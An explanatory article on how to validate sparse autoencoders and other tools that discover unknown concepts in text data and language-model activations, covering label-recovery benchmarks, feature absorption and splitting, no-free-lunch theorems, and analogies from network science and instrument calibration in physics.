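# How to validate tools that search for unknown concepts

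## Tools that look for unknown concepts and why they are hard to test

Concept discovery means using software to find properties of data that nobody specified in advance. The data may be a collection of documents, a catalogue of measurements or the internal signals of a neural network. The output is usually a list of groups of similar items, items that stand out from the rest, or recurring properties with short descriptions, such as "mentions a tennis match". Social scientists use these tools to look for properties of text that predict an outcome they care about. AI researchers use them to see what a language model represents while it works. Validating such a tool means establishing how much of its list is real and how much the list leaves out. Both are hard because people generally use these tools when they don't already have a correct list to compare against.

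A concept is a property that an input may or may not have and that people can describe in words. "Unknown" can mean two things. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) use it for a concept that the researcher could not have named beforehand as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, everybody knows what surprise is, but an analyst of news headlines may not have thought that it predicts clicks. A more demanding sense covers concepts for which people have no word or idea yet. A tool could be good at finding familiar concepts that nobody thought to ask about and still miss the ones without a name, so it matters which kind a validation tests.

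### Learning with and without labels

Suppose an online shop has 10,000 customer complaints. An employee marks 500 of them as "late delivery" or "something else", and a program learns from those marks how to sort the other 9,500. This is supervised learning, and it is simple to test. The employee holds back 100 of the marked complaints from training and counts how often the program marks them the same way.

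An unsupervised program gets all 10,000 complaints without any marks and reports whatever structure it finds. It might find 200 complaints about a chemical smell from the packaging, which nobody at the shop knew to ask about. The employee can read those 200 and confirm that they belong together, but this will not show whether the program missed 150 complaints about a faulty zip.

Three families of unsupervised tools are relevant here. Clustering divides items into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble items in other groups. A common method, k-means, turns each complaint into a list of numbers and places k centre points among them. It then assigns each complaint to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats those last two steps until little changes. The user picks k, and the method produces k groups even when the data contains no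 groups.

Anomaly detection looks for unusual items by modeling what ordinary ones look like and scoring each item by how badly it fits that model. But a complaint full of garbled characters can score as high as the first report of a dangerous fault.

Sparse dictionary learning suits items that have several properties at once. A customer may write about a late parcel, a rude driver and a broken lid in a single message. K-means would have to put that message in one group, but a dictionary method can represent it as the sum of three entries from a dictionary that may hold thousands. "Sparse" means that each item uses only a few entries. The sparse autoencoder, the subject of most of the current argument, builds directly on this decades-old idea.

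### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model handles text as lists of numbers. At a given layer, its internal state for one word or word fragment is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, the activation vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simple network that learns to copy these vectors while using only a few of its own units at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. The encoder takes the activation vector x and computes

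h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

where W_E is a table of learned weights, b_E is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of h is one latent, the basic output unit of the tool. There are usually many more latents than numbers in x, but for any one input nearly all of them are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the few that remain:

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

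Each latent has its own column in W_D, which one can picture as an arrow in the space of activations. The rebuilt vector is the sum of the arrows of the active latents, each multiplied by that latent's value, plus a constant offset. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by a weight λ. Without a penalty, a network with more latents than dimensions could copy its input without finding any structure in it. The designers also hold every arrow at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the latents tiny and the arrows long. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the K largest latents for each input, setting the rest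 to zero.

This procedure doesn't name the latents. To name one, a researcher collects texts on which it has a high value and asks a person, or more often a language model, what the texts have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues reprint descriptions such as "Protests or actions of dissent", from an SAE for news headlines, and "A person named Katie or Kathryn", from one for speeches in the US Congress. A finding therefore consists of a latent and its description, and either can be wrong even if the other is fine.

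SAEs are one of several related tools in use at the end of 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reviews transcoders, which imitate what a component of the model does to its input, and crosscoders, which look for features across several layers. Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write the description and another to rebuild the activation from it. They used the pair to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

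### Why not read the neurons directly?

A network's own units, its neurons, often seem to stand for more than one thing each, which makes them less convenient to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

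The usual explanation has two parts. One is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each feature as a direction in the space of activations and represents an input by adding up the directions of the features present. (A feature is a unit of structure in the data or the activations, the thing a discovery tool tries to recover.) Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write this as

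f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the model's representation of the text x, each a is a fixed direction, and each z is the strength of one feature in that text. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", the strengths would be above zero for tennis, Djokovic, Nadal, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory, and zero for almost everything else. The SAE's decoder has the same form as this formula. If the hypothesis is right and training goes well, the decoder's directions should align with the true ones.

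The other part is superposition, in which a network holds more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles, which caused some interference between them.

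Storing five features in a plane, as arrows evenly spaced at 72 degrees, shows why rarity matters. If one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours each get a false reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the other two read −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negatives to zero, only the active feature remains. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads 0.19, which the subtraction removes, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62 and remains. The network therefore misses both active features and detects an absent one. If features are rare, such collisions are rare too, and the extra storage is worth the occasional mistake.

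Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Doubts have grown recently. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known image model in this literature, and that poor tools and fixable design faults had made neurons look more tangled than they are. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents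 write descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy, measured against random text, whether the neuron would fire on a passage.

Testing a description against random text is an easy test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, reserves its strongest grade of evidence for descriptions that also hold up on near misses and counterexamples. Still, if the Goodfire results hold, they weaken the main reason for training SAEs. They change the problem of validation much less, because somebody still has to check which entries in a catalogue of neurons with machine-written descriptions are right and what the catalogue lacks.

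### What a good reconstruction leaves open

An SAE's reconstruction error is a readily available score, but a low error doesn't show that the tool found the right features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which may be active at a time, could reconstruct everything perfectly. Nobody would learn anything from this SAE, because it would amount to a lookup table with one entry per activation.

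An SAE with the wrong features can also have a lower loss than one with the true features. For example, two features, "mammal" and "pig", might be stored as arrows of length one at right angles. Every text about a pig is also about a mammal, so its activation is the sum of both arrows. An SAE with the true features needs two latents of value 1 to rebuild this activation, which gives a penalty of 2λ. Another SAE might have a "mammal" latent and a second latent whose arrow points halfway between the two. It can rebuild the same activation using only the second latent, with a value of 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. Both SAEs reconstruct texts about pigs and other mammals perfectly, so the second has the lower loss, even though its "mammal" latent is zero on every text about a pig. Researchers call this feature absorption. An analyst who trusted that latent would wrongly conclude that texts about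 pigs do not mention mammals.

Reconstruction would identify the true dictionary under certain conditions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that if activations are sparse sums of features, and the inputs include every combination of features up to the sparsity limit, then only the true dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with as few entries overall and as few per input. The pig example breaks the second condition, since no text has the pig concept without the mammal concept. Another of their theorems, about what approximate dictionaries recover, does allow for such hierarchies. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, and researchers still want to find out whether activations are sparse sums at all.

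Experiments support the pessimistic reading. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used artificial data with known features and found that a tool can reconstruct the data well while recovering those features poorly. The prose-writing tool has a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that its descriptions let the second model recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations, but that some descriptions contain plainly false statements about the text, such as naming a king the passage never mentions.

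A conclusive test would need ground truth, meaning the features that really generated the data, and nobody has that for a working language model. Researchers instead take concepts that people have already named and annotated, such as whether a review is positive, and check whether some latent fires on the right texts. Benchmarks such as SAEBench include this test because annotated collections are plentiful and the test is easy to run and gives a numerical score. But the score covers only concepts that somebody thought to annotate.

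### Precision, recall and F1

Most of these tests treat a latent as a yes-or-no detector and count its mistakes. Say that 100 texts in a collection have the concept "mentions a tennis match". A latent fires on 80 texts, and 60 of those really do mention one. Precision is the share of its firings that are correct, 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the tennis texts that it caught, 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

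F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

An ordinary average of precision and recall would give almost the same figure here, but it can give a useless detector a moderate score. If 100 texts in a collection of 10,000 contain the concept, a latent that fires on every text has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The ordinary average is about 0.5, while F1 is about 0.02.

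The same arithmetic applies to the whole tool. For example, a tool might report 80 finds in data generated by 100 real features, with 60 of those finds each matching a different real feature. Its reliability, the share of reported finds that are real, is 0.75. Its completeness, the share of real features that it found, is 0.60. A high score for one latent on one concept doesn't establish either figure.

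Outside the laboratory, reliability is easier to estimate than completeness, because a researcher can draw 50 of the tool's finds at random and check each one. Estimating completeness requires knowing how many features there were to find (100 in the example), and nobody knows that number in real data.

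## When finding known concepts is evidence about unknown ones

People use a discovery tool because it may find concepts they did not expect, but they usually score it on concepts they did expect. One can set out the problem as an argument:

1. A discovery tool is valuable because it can find concepts that nobody had in mind.
2. A label-recovery test, which scores the tool by how well its latents match labelled concepts, measures how well it finds concepts that somebody did have in mind.
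3. The score carries over to the other concepts only if the tool finds both kinds equally easily.
4. Checking this directly would take a list of the concepts nobody had in mind, which is what people wanted from the tool in the first place.

So the score alone cannot show that the tool finds unknown concepts. Most of the dispute is about when the condition in premise 3 holds, which depends on what "unknown" means, how people chose the labelled concepts, and what makes a feature easy to find.

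### Familiar concepts and concepts without a word

An analyst who learns that surprise predicts clicks on headlines already knew what surprise was, but not that it predicted clicks. Other researchers may well have labelled surprise for their own purposes. A list of labelled concepts is therefore a sample, though a skewed one, of the familiar concepts that a tool might find. A tester can make the sample less skewed, for example by drawing 200 texts at random, asking several people to write down every property they notice, and annotating some of those properties across the whole collection. This would add familiar concepts that no benchmark designer had thought of.

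A labelled list cannot test whether a tool finds concepts that people have no word or idea for yet, because it cannot contain them. The tester has to argue from how the tool works instead. SAE training never uses labels, which suggests that having a name does not directly affect whether a concept is found. But people tend to name things that are common and have clear boundaries, and both properties may make a feature easier to find. The step that writes descriptions does depend on words, so a latent could fire on exactly the right texts and still get the description of the nearest familiar concept.

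Peng and colleagues, who argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts than to detecting specified ones, offer a partial answer. Once the tool has suggested a concept, an analyst can annotate the data for that concept and test the hypothesis without using the latent. This protects the analyst from false finds even if the latent is unreliable, but the analyst can still miss features that no latent picked up.

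### How a score of 80% can hide a recovery rate of 9.5%

Suppose a model's activations contain 10,000 features. People have labeled 500 of them, 440 common and 60 rare. Of the 9,500 unlabeled features, only 500 are common. A tool finds 90% of common features and 5% of rare ones, whether or not they are labeled.

| | Named | Named and found | Unnamed | Unnamed and found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 440 | 396 | 500 | 450 |
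| Rare | 60 | 3 | 9,000 | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 399 (79.8%) | 9,500 | 900 (9.5%) |

In this invented example, the label-recovery test gives 79.8%. Even if every annotation is correct, that figure is a poor predictor of how well the tool recovers unnamed features, because common features make up 88% of the named list and only about 5% of the unnamed features. Tests on synthetic data suggest that tools recover frequent features first.

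The same imbalance can cause a benchmark to rank two tools in the wrong order. Suppose a rival tool finds 80% of common features and 30% of rare ones. It recovers 370 of the 500 named features, or 74%, so the benchmark would rank it below the first tool. But it finds 3,100 of the unnamed features, more than three times as many as the first tool does.

### Reweighting by frequency

Opinion pollsters have a standard repair for a sample with too many old people in it. They work out the result for each age group separately and then combine the groups in the proportions of the whole population. A tester can do the same with frequency bands. The named concepts give a recovery rate of 396/440, or 90%, for common features and 3/60, or 5%, for rare ones. If the tester knows how many unnamed features each band contains, the estimate for the unnamed features is

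(500 × 0.90 + 9,000 × 0.05) / 9,500 ≈ 9.5%

which is correct. But it is correct only under two conditions.

One assumption is that, within a band, the tool finds named and unnamed concepts at the same rate. Perhaps the rare named concepts are mostly things like towns and diseases, which are easy to tell apart, and the tool finds 5% of them but only 1% of the rare unnamed features. The true figure would then be 5.7%, but the reweighted estimate would still be 9.5%. Narrower bands can help, as can grouping features by how strongly they show up in the activations or how often they occur together. But the example has only 60 rare named concepts, and every further division leaves fewer in each group.

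The other condition is that the tester knows how frequent the unnamed features are. Testers usually don't, because they can't count how often a feature occurs before finding it. The features that the tool finds aren't a representative sample either. Half of the 900 unnamed features it found are common, so a tester who assumed the same mix among all the unnamed ones would estimate a recovery rate of 47.5%.

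We can correct for this much as ecologists estimate a fish population from a partial catch. If the tool finds 5% of rare features and has found 450 unnamed ones, there should be 450/0.05 = 9,000 rare unnamed features. But the 5% comes from three successes in 60, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 14%, which puts the total anywhere between about 3,200 and 43,000. False finds also inflate the estimate, since 100 spurious rare finds would add 2,000 features that don't exist. The calculation also leaves out any features so rare that the named list has none of them and the tool finds none.

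Reporting the two rates separately is still worthwhile, because a reader can see the tool's weakness from "90% of common concepts and 3 out of 60 rare ones" but not from the combined rate of 79.8%.

### Labels are not ground truth

The example relies on the assumption that every named concept corresponds to a real feature, so a tool that fails to find one has made a mistake. Network scientists have questioned the same assumption in their field. Community detection methods divide a network into groups using only its links, such as friendships. To test a method, researchers commonly compare its groups with recorded labels, such as each member's school year, and treat the labels as the right answer.

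Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argue that it is a mistake to judge a community detection method by how well its groups match known labels. A poor match may mean that the method performed badly. But it may also mean that the labels are unrelated to the network's links, that the labels and the groups reflect different aspects of the network, or that the network has no groups to find. The match alone doesn't show which of these four explanations is right.

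All four have counterparts in a neural network. Suppose no latent of an SAE matches the labelled concept "sarcasm". The SAE may be poor. The model may not represent sarcasm, or it may represent mock praise and bitter understatement as separate features that the annotators lumped together. Or its activations at that layer may not be sums of a few features, in which case no SAE would do well. A supervised classifier that can detect sarcasm from the same activations would show that the information is present, but would leave the other explanations open.

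The choice of label can matter a great deal, as the best-known test network in this field shows. Wayne Zachary recorded the friendships among 34 members of a karate club that later split into two factions, and researchers have used the factions as the right answer ever since. Peel and colleagues used a stochastic block model, a statistical model in which the chance of a link between two people depends only on their groups, to examine the possible ways of dividing the club in two. They found two separate sets of good divisions. One roughly matches the factions, and the other, which fits the links better under this model, separates leaders from followers. A variant of the model that allows for some people having more friends than others comes closer to the factions.

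The variant is therefore the better method when judged by the factions. But if Zachary had recorded the club's officers instead, the original model might have scored better on the same friendship network.

A good match with known labels can also mislead. In a network of political blogs, many methods recover the liberal and conservative camps, and researchers took this as a sign that the methods worked. Later analyses found considerable structure within each camp. Peel and colleagues think people overlooked it partly because the two labels provided such a simple explanation. In an article from the Santa Fe Institute, Larremore compares validation against such labels to a teacher who responds only when students raise points the teacher already knows.

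Peel and colleagues still want to use labels, and they propose a test of whether a set of labels is relevant to a network. The test groups the network's members by label, fits a block model to those groups, and calculates how much information it would take to record all the links given that model. It then shuffles the labels among the members many times and repeats the calculation. If the real labels rarely give a lower figure than the shuffled ones, they are probably irrelevant.

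In eight of nine networks of malaria genes, knowing which parasite a gene came from did not significantly help explain the network's structure. Failing to recover those labels in these eight networks would not have shown that a method was faulty. In a law firm, most of the five recorded attributes of the lawyers were related to who befriended or advised whom, so there was no good reason to treat any one attribute as the correct answer.

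### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Peel and colleagues also prove two theorems about the search for a best method. The first is that the links alone cannot determine the true groups. Any network could have come from a process that put everyone in one group and drew the links by chance, or from one that put each person in a separate group and specified every link. To choose between these explanations, a method has to make assumptions about how networks arise.

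The other is a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Somebody gets oatmeal for breakfast on three days and predicts each morning, from the days before, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Whatever rule the person uses, it makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last, so its average error rate is exactly one half. This holds for a rule that expects tomorrow to be like today, for one that expects the opposite, and for one that always predicts "tasty".

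For community detection, the average runs over every pairing of a network with a "correct" grouping. Peel and colleagues measured accuracy by adjusted mutual information, which is how much one grouping reveals about another, corrected for the amount expected by chance. In *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection*, McCarthy, Chen and Ebner (2019) pointed out that the usual correction considers only groupings with the same group sizes. This gives a slight advantage, which they called "a free morsel", to anyone who always guesses that all members form one group, or that each forms a group alone. The advantage is at most one divided by the number of possible groupings, which is 115,975 for ten members.

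McCarthy and colleagues removed it by correcting for chance over all possible groupings. Their theorem holds exactly and covers clustering in general. They admit that the improvement is arguably pedantic, and it makes no practical difference to someone choosing a tool.

A more serious objection is that the average gives every pairing equal weight. Peixoto (2021), in *No free lunch in community detection?*, notes that this amounts to assuming that the network and its groups are random and unrelated to each other, in which case nobody could do better than guess. Peixoto's version of the theorem is that "all algorithms perform equally poorly". Sterkenburg and Grünwald likewise describe the equal weighting in the original theorems as an assumption that learning is impossible.

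Peixoto distinguishes real structure from random pairings by checking whether knowing the groups makes the network shorter to describe. If a coin flip decides every link among 100 people, recording the network takes 4,950 bits, one for each pair, and no grouping will shorten this appreciably. But if the people fall into two groups of 50, with links between 90% of pairs within a group and only 10% of pairs across groups, somebody who knows the groups can record the links in about 2,300 bits. Recording who belongs to which group adds at most 100 bits. Networks like this are a vanishingly small share of all possible networks, so they hardly affect the theorem's average, but they are the ones people use community detection for.

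There is evidence that real data are far from random in this sense and that some methods do better than others on all kinds of real data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) turned tables of data, such as records of flight delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to predict the labels, although the tables had nothing in common with photographs.

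Peixoto and Kirkley (2022), in *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection*, compared methods on more than 500 real networks without using labels. They measured how short a description each method could give of a network together with its groups. A flexible, hierarchical version of the block model gave the shortest description for the vast majority of networks. When a specialised method gave a shorter one, the difference was usually small.

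Comparing description lengths avoids the problem with labels and, unlike a reconstruction score alone, takes into account the complexity of a method's groups. But the shorter description isn't necessarily the true one. For example, an SAE that absorbs "mammal" into "pig" gives a shorter description than one with the right features.

The no-free-lunch theorems therefore allow success on labelled concepts to be evidence about other concepts in real data, but only under an assumption about how the two are related. McCarthy and colleagues describe the practical form of this assumption as a hope that the benchmark domain matches the domain where people will use the method. Testers can at least state which similarities they are relying on.

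### Calibrating an instrument when nobody knows the answer

Experimental scientists have faced this kind of circle for much longer. The sociologist Harry Collins called it the experimenters' regress. Scientists judge whether a result is correct by whether a good instrument produced it, but they judge whether an instrument is good by whether it produces correct results. Sometimes there is an easy way out. Collins studied a physicist who struggled to build a new type of laser, and everyone agreed that the laser would be working when it could vaporise concrete. But scientists looking for something that nobody has ever detected may have no such test.

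Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves around 1970. The physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large metal bars, but six other experiments found nothing. According to Collins, the results could not settle who was right, because nobody knew what a working detector should show.

The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, describes how Weber's critics calibrated their detectors with pulses of known energy as a substitute signal. The critics could detect the pulses, but Weber's method of analysis could not. They had also exchanged data and programs to check one another's work, and had found a programming error in Weber's analysis that created false detections.

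Collins replies that calibration need not end the argument, because one can dispute whether the substitute resembles a real gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the calibration. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin grants that the case is unusual, but argues that the substitute is clearly adequate in most experiments and that physicists work to establish this when it is in doubt. Weber had suggested that the real pulses were longer than people expected. The critics searched for long pulses and ran Weber's method on their own data, and found nothing with either approach.

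Franklin has the stronger argument, at least against a doubt as specific as Weber's. The possibility that real pulses are longer can be tested, unlike a vague worry that the real signal might be different. LIGO, the observatory that eventually detected gravitational waves, has secretly added artificial signals to its own data to see whether its analysts would find them. The labelled concepts in a label-recovery test are substitute signals too. Someone who suspects that unknown concepts are rarer or weaker can vary rarity and strength among the labelled ones and see how recovery changes.

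Collins's worry remains serious where nobody has thought of the relevant difference. The encyclopedia gives an example from particle physics, described by the historian Peter Galison. Physicists designed an experiment to study a type of neutrino collision that produces a high-energy muon, so they set the equipment to record an event only if it contained one. Neutral currents, a different kind of interaction that physicists had not yet observed, produce no such muon. The equipment could have been calibrated perfectly with the expected collisions and still have discarded every neutral-current event. The physicists changed the setting only after others stressed to them that the search for neutral currents was important.

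A related risk is that an instrument tuned to reproduce known results may still miss unknown ones. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo looked for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge and at first measured charges of every size. He moved two plates in the apparatus further apart, got only whole-number charges, and reported no sign of fractional ones. The encyclopedia defends this procedure because earlier experiments had strongly supported whole-number charges, so an apparatus that could not reproduce them was not working. That seems right, but the check did not by itself show that the apparatus would have registered a fractional charge. Similarly, adjusting an SAE until it recovers the labelled concepts does not by itself show that it would find unknown ones.

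### Agreement and prediction as substitutes for a right answer

One can also test an instrument without any known signal. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists assessed thermometers before they had one they could trust. Checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms requires knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This gave Regnault grounds to reject mercury as the standard without knowing the true temperatures.

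Agreement among the air thermometers did not prove them right, since they might all have had the same error. Likewise, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point have the same sparsity penalty, so both may absorb "mammal" into "pig". Agreement between different kinds of instrument is better evidence. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the example of small dense bodies in cells, which appear in the same pattern under microscopes that work on quite different physical principles. Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if the microscopes all produced the same illusion.

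Psychologists often measure traits that have no accepted measure, so they use another approach. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, 1955) proposed judging a test by whether its scores behave as a theory of the trait predicts. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, for instance, scores should rise before an exam and should not depend much on how well people read. No single result is conclusive, and a failed prediction may mean that the theory is wrong rather than the questionnaire.

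A tester can treat Premise 3 of the circular argument as a prediction of this kind. If having a well-known name doesn't affect whether the tool finds a concept, the tool should recover concepts from established benchmarks at the same rate as equally common concepts that readers wrote down from randomly chosen texts. A large gap would be evidence against applying the benchmark score to other concepts. If there is no gap, the tester has some reason to apply the score to familiar concepts that are about as common, but not to concepts that no reader could have described.

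### When the circle does harm

How much this matters depends on how people use the score. A social scientist who wants a few new hypotheses about headlines, and will test each of them on fresh annotations, can tolerate a tool that misses most features. Here, a label-recovery test is a reasonable way to screen out broken tools. If an SAE misses common concepts that a simple classifier can detect from the same activations, probably either something needs fixing or the concepts need splitting.

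The circle is also fairly harmless when the unknown concepts are likely to resemble the labelled ones. For example, a shop with records of 40 past product faults could check whether the tool would have picked out each fault from the first 50 complaints about it. If next year's faults produce complaints that are similar in number and content, the result is a fair forecast of how many the tool will catch.

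People do real harm when they use the score to tune tools meant for rare features or to choose between them, as with the rival tool that scored 74%. They do the most harm when they draw conclusions from what a tool did not find. An auditor might read all of an SAE's latents, see nothing alarming, and cite a score of 79.8% as evidence that the model contains nothing alarming. In the example above, that auditor would have seen only 1,299 of the 10,000 features.

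## Scoring a tool against concepts labelled in advance

To get a figure like the 79.8% above, a tester has to decide which concepts to use, which latents count as a match for each one, and how to turn the matches into a score. Each decision can change the result a great deal.

### One latent at a time

The simplest version in current use is k-sparse probing, one of the eight evaluations in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues took 35 yes-or-no tasks from five text datasets, such as recognising a person's profession from a short biography or the programming language of a file on GitHub. For each task, they ran 4,000 training texts through the SAE and averaged each latent's value over each text. They picked the k latents whose averages differed most between texts with and without the concept, trained a simple classifier on those k averages, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 new texts. They tried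 k = 1, 2 and 5 but concentrated on 1, because a concept is easiest to work with if a single latent represents it.

They also chose the texts so that at least a fifth of them had the concept, which makes the test easier than discovery. Take a latent that fires on 90% of the texts with a concept and 5% of the others. If 20% of the texts have the concept, the latent classifies 94% of the texts correctly, and 82% of its firings are correct. If only one text in a thousand has it, fewer than 2% of the firings are correct. An analyst reading the texts the latent fires on would probably never guess the concept, unless the strongest firings were correct much more often than the rest.

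The scores fell within a narrow range and barely distinguished the SAE designs. All the SAEs beat a baseline that used single entries of the model's activation vector instead of latents. The best one-latent results came from the original ReLU design with more than 200 latents active at a time, although other designs beat it on five of the eight evaluations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an audit in which accuracy on synthetic data stayed above 0.99 even when SAEs differed widely in how well they recovered the true features.

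With k = 1, at most 35 latents affect the final score, out of about 65,000 in the largest SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained themselves. They acknowledge that their labelled concepts are a small subset of what a language model encodes.

### Chess and Othello boards

An earlier study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), used board games to get a longer and more systematic list of concepts. It tested small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. A transcript lists only the moves, but predicting legal moves requires some record of the board, and simple classifiers can read the board from the models' activations. Chess has 12 kinds of piece (counting the colours separately) and 64 squares, which gives 768 properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has 128 such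 properties.

Their first score, coverage, looks for the best single latent for each property. A latent counts as "on" when it exceeds some fraction of its maximum value, and the score is the average of the best F1 over all properties:

coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ (best F1 of any latent for property g)

where G is the list of properties. Their second score, board reconstruction, lets several latents contribute. Using 1,000 games, they listed the latents that detected each property with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any latent on its list fired, and compared the predicted board with the real one.

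| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Supervised classifiers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two scores for chess differ so much because many latents stand for an arrangement of pieces. For example, a latent might fire only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4. If 40% of the positions with a knight on f3 also have a pawn on e4, the latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so its F1 is 0.57. Three such latents, for different arrangements, could together detect nearly every knight on f3.

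The supervised classifiers recovered information from the activations that the SAEs failed to isolate. Shi and colleagues also had a second list of 15 strategic concepts, such as whether a piece is pinned. They report that the classifiers scored below an F1 of 0.95 on six of these, and that the SAEs also did worst on those six, perhaps because the model represents them only weakly.

A tool can score well on some labels without finding the concepts they name. For example, an SAE latent can do well on "white rook on a1" by firing early in the game, when the rook usually hasn't moved. At layer 1 of a chess model, where classifiers find little information about the board, SAE latents still achieved a reconstruction score of 0.52. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces on their starting squares. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent check in the language-model benchmarks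 they reviewed.

Coverage starts from the list of properties, so a latent that matches nothing on the list doesn't lower the score. Zhang (2026), a master's thesis on a smaller version of Othello, started from the latents and looked for the combination of hand-made game properties that best predicted each one. In the first layer, 58.1% of a transcoder's latents had a match with an F1 above 0.99. This share comes closer to measuring reliability than coverage does. But a latent without a match may be faulty, or it may stand for something that isn't on the list, which is what people hope to discover.

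### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several latents share what people would treat as one concept. A larger dictionary might replace a "late delivery" latent with one for parcels delayed by snow and another for parcels sent to the wrong address. This extra detail does not always reflect anything in the data. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, generated points from two round clouds in a 100-dimensional space, so there were only two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. In the language model GPT-2 Small, they found that a simple either-or property of sentences was spread across at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common, so an analyst examining the latents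 one by one would have been unlikely to spot the property.

Feature absorption is the problem with the "mammal" latent that is silent on texts about pigs. SAEBench measures it with first letters, which a program can label without mistakes. A "starts with S" latent may fire on 95% of the words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%, because latents for particular words have taken over. To detect this, the benchmark trains a classifier for each letter, which gives a direction in the space of activations. It then works out how much of a word's activation along that direction comes from the letter's main latents and how much from others:

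absorption = other latents / (other latents + main latents)

If the "starts with S" latent contributes 2 to the activation for "snake" and a "snake" latent contributes 6, the absorption for that word is 0.75. The overall score is the average over all test words that the classifier gets right, counting zero for words whose main latents are sufficient on their own. Absorption increased with dictionary size in all the designs that Karvonen and colleagues tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. These contain a series of nested dictionaries, and the first few latents have to reconstruct the activations without the rest.

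Whether a label-recovery test detects either problem depends on the matching rule. If five latents each cover a different fifth of a concept, none has an F1 above 0.33, so a one-to-one test scores the concept as largely missing. The "starts with S" latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.95, which gives an F1 of 0.97. Absorption therefore barely lowers the one-to-one score, although anyone relying on the latent would be wrong about one S-word in twenty for no apparent reason.

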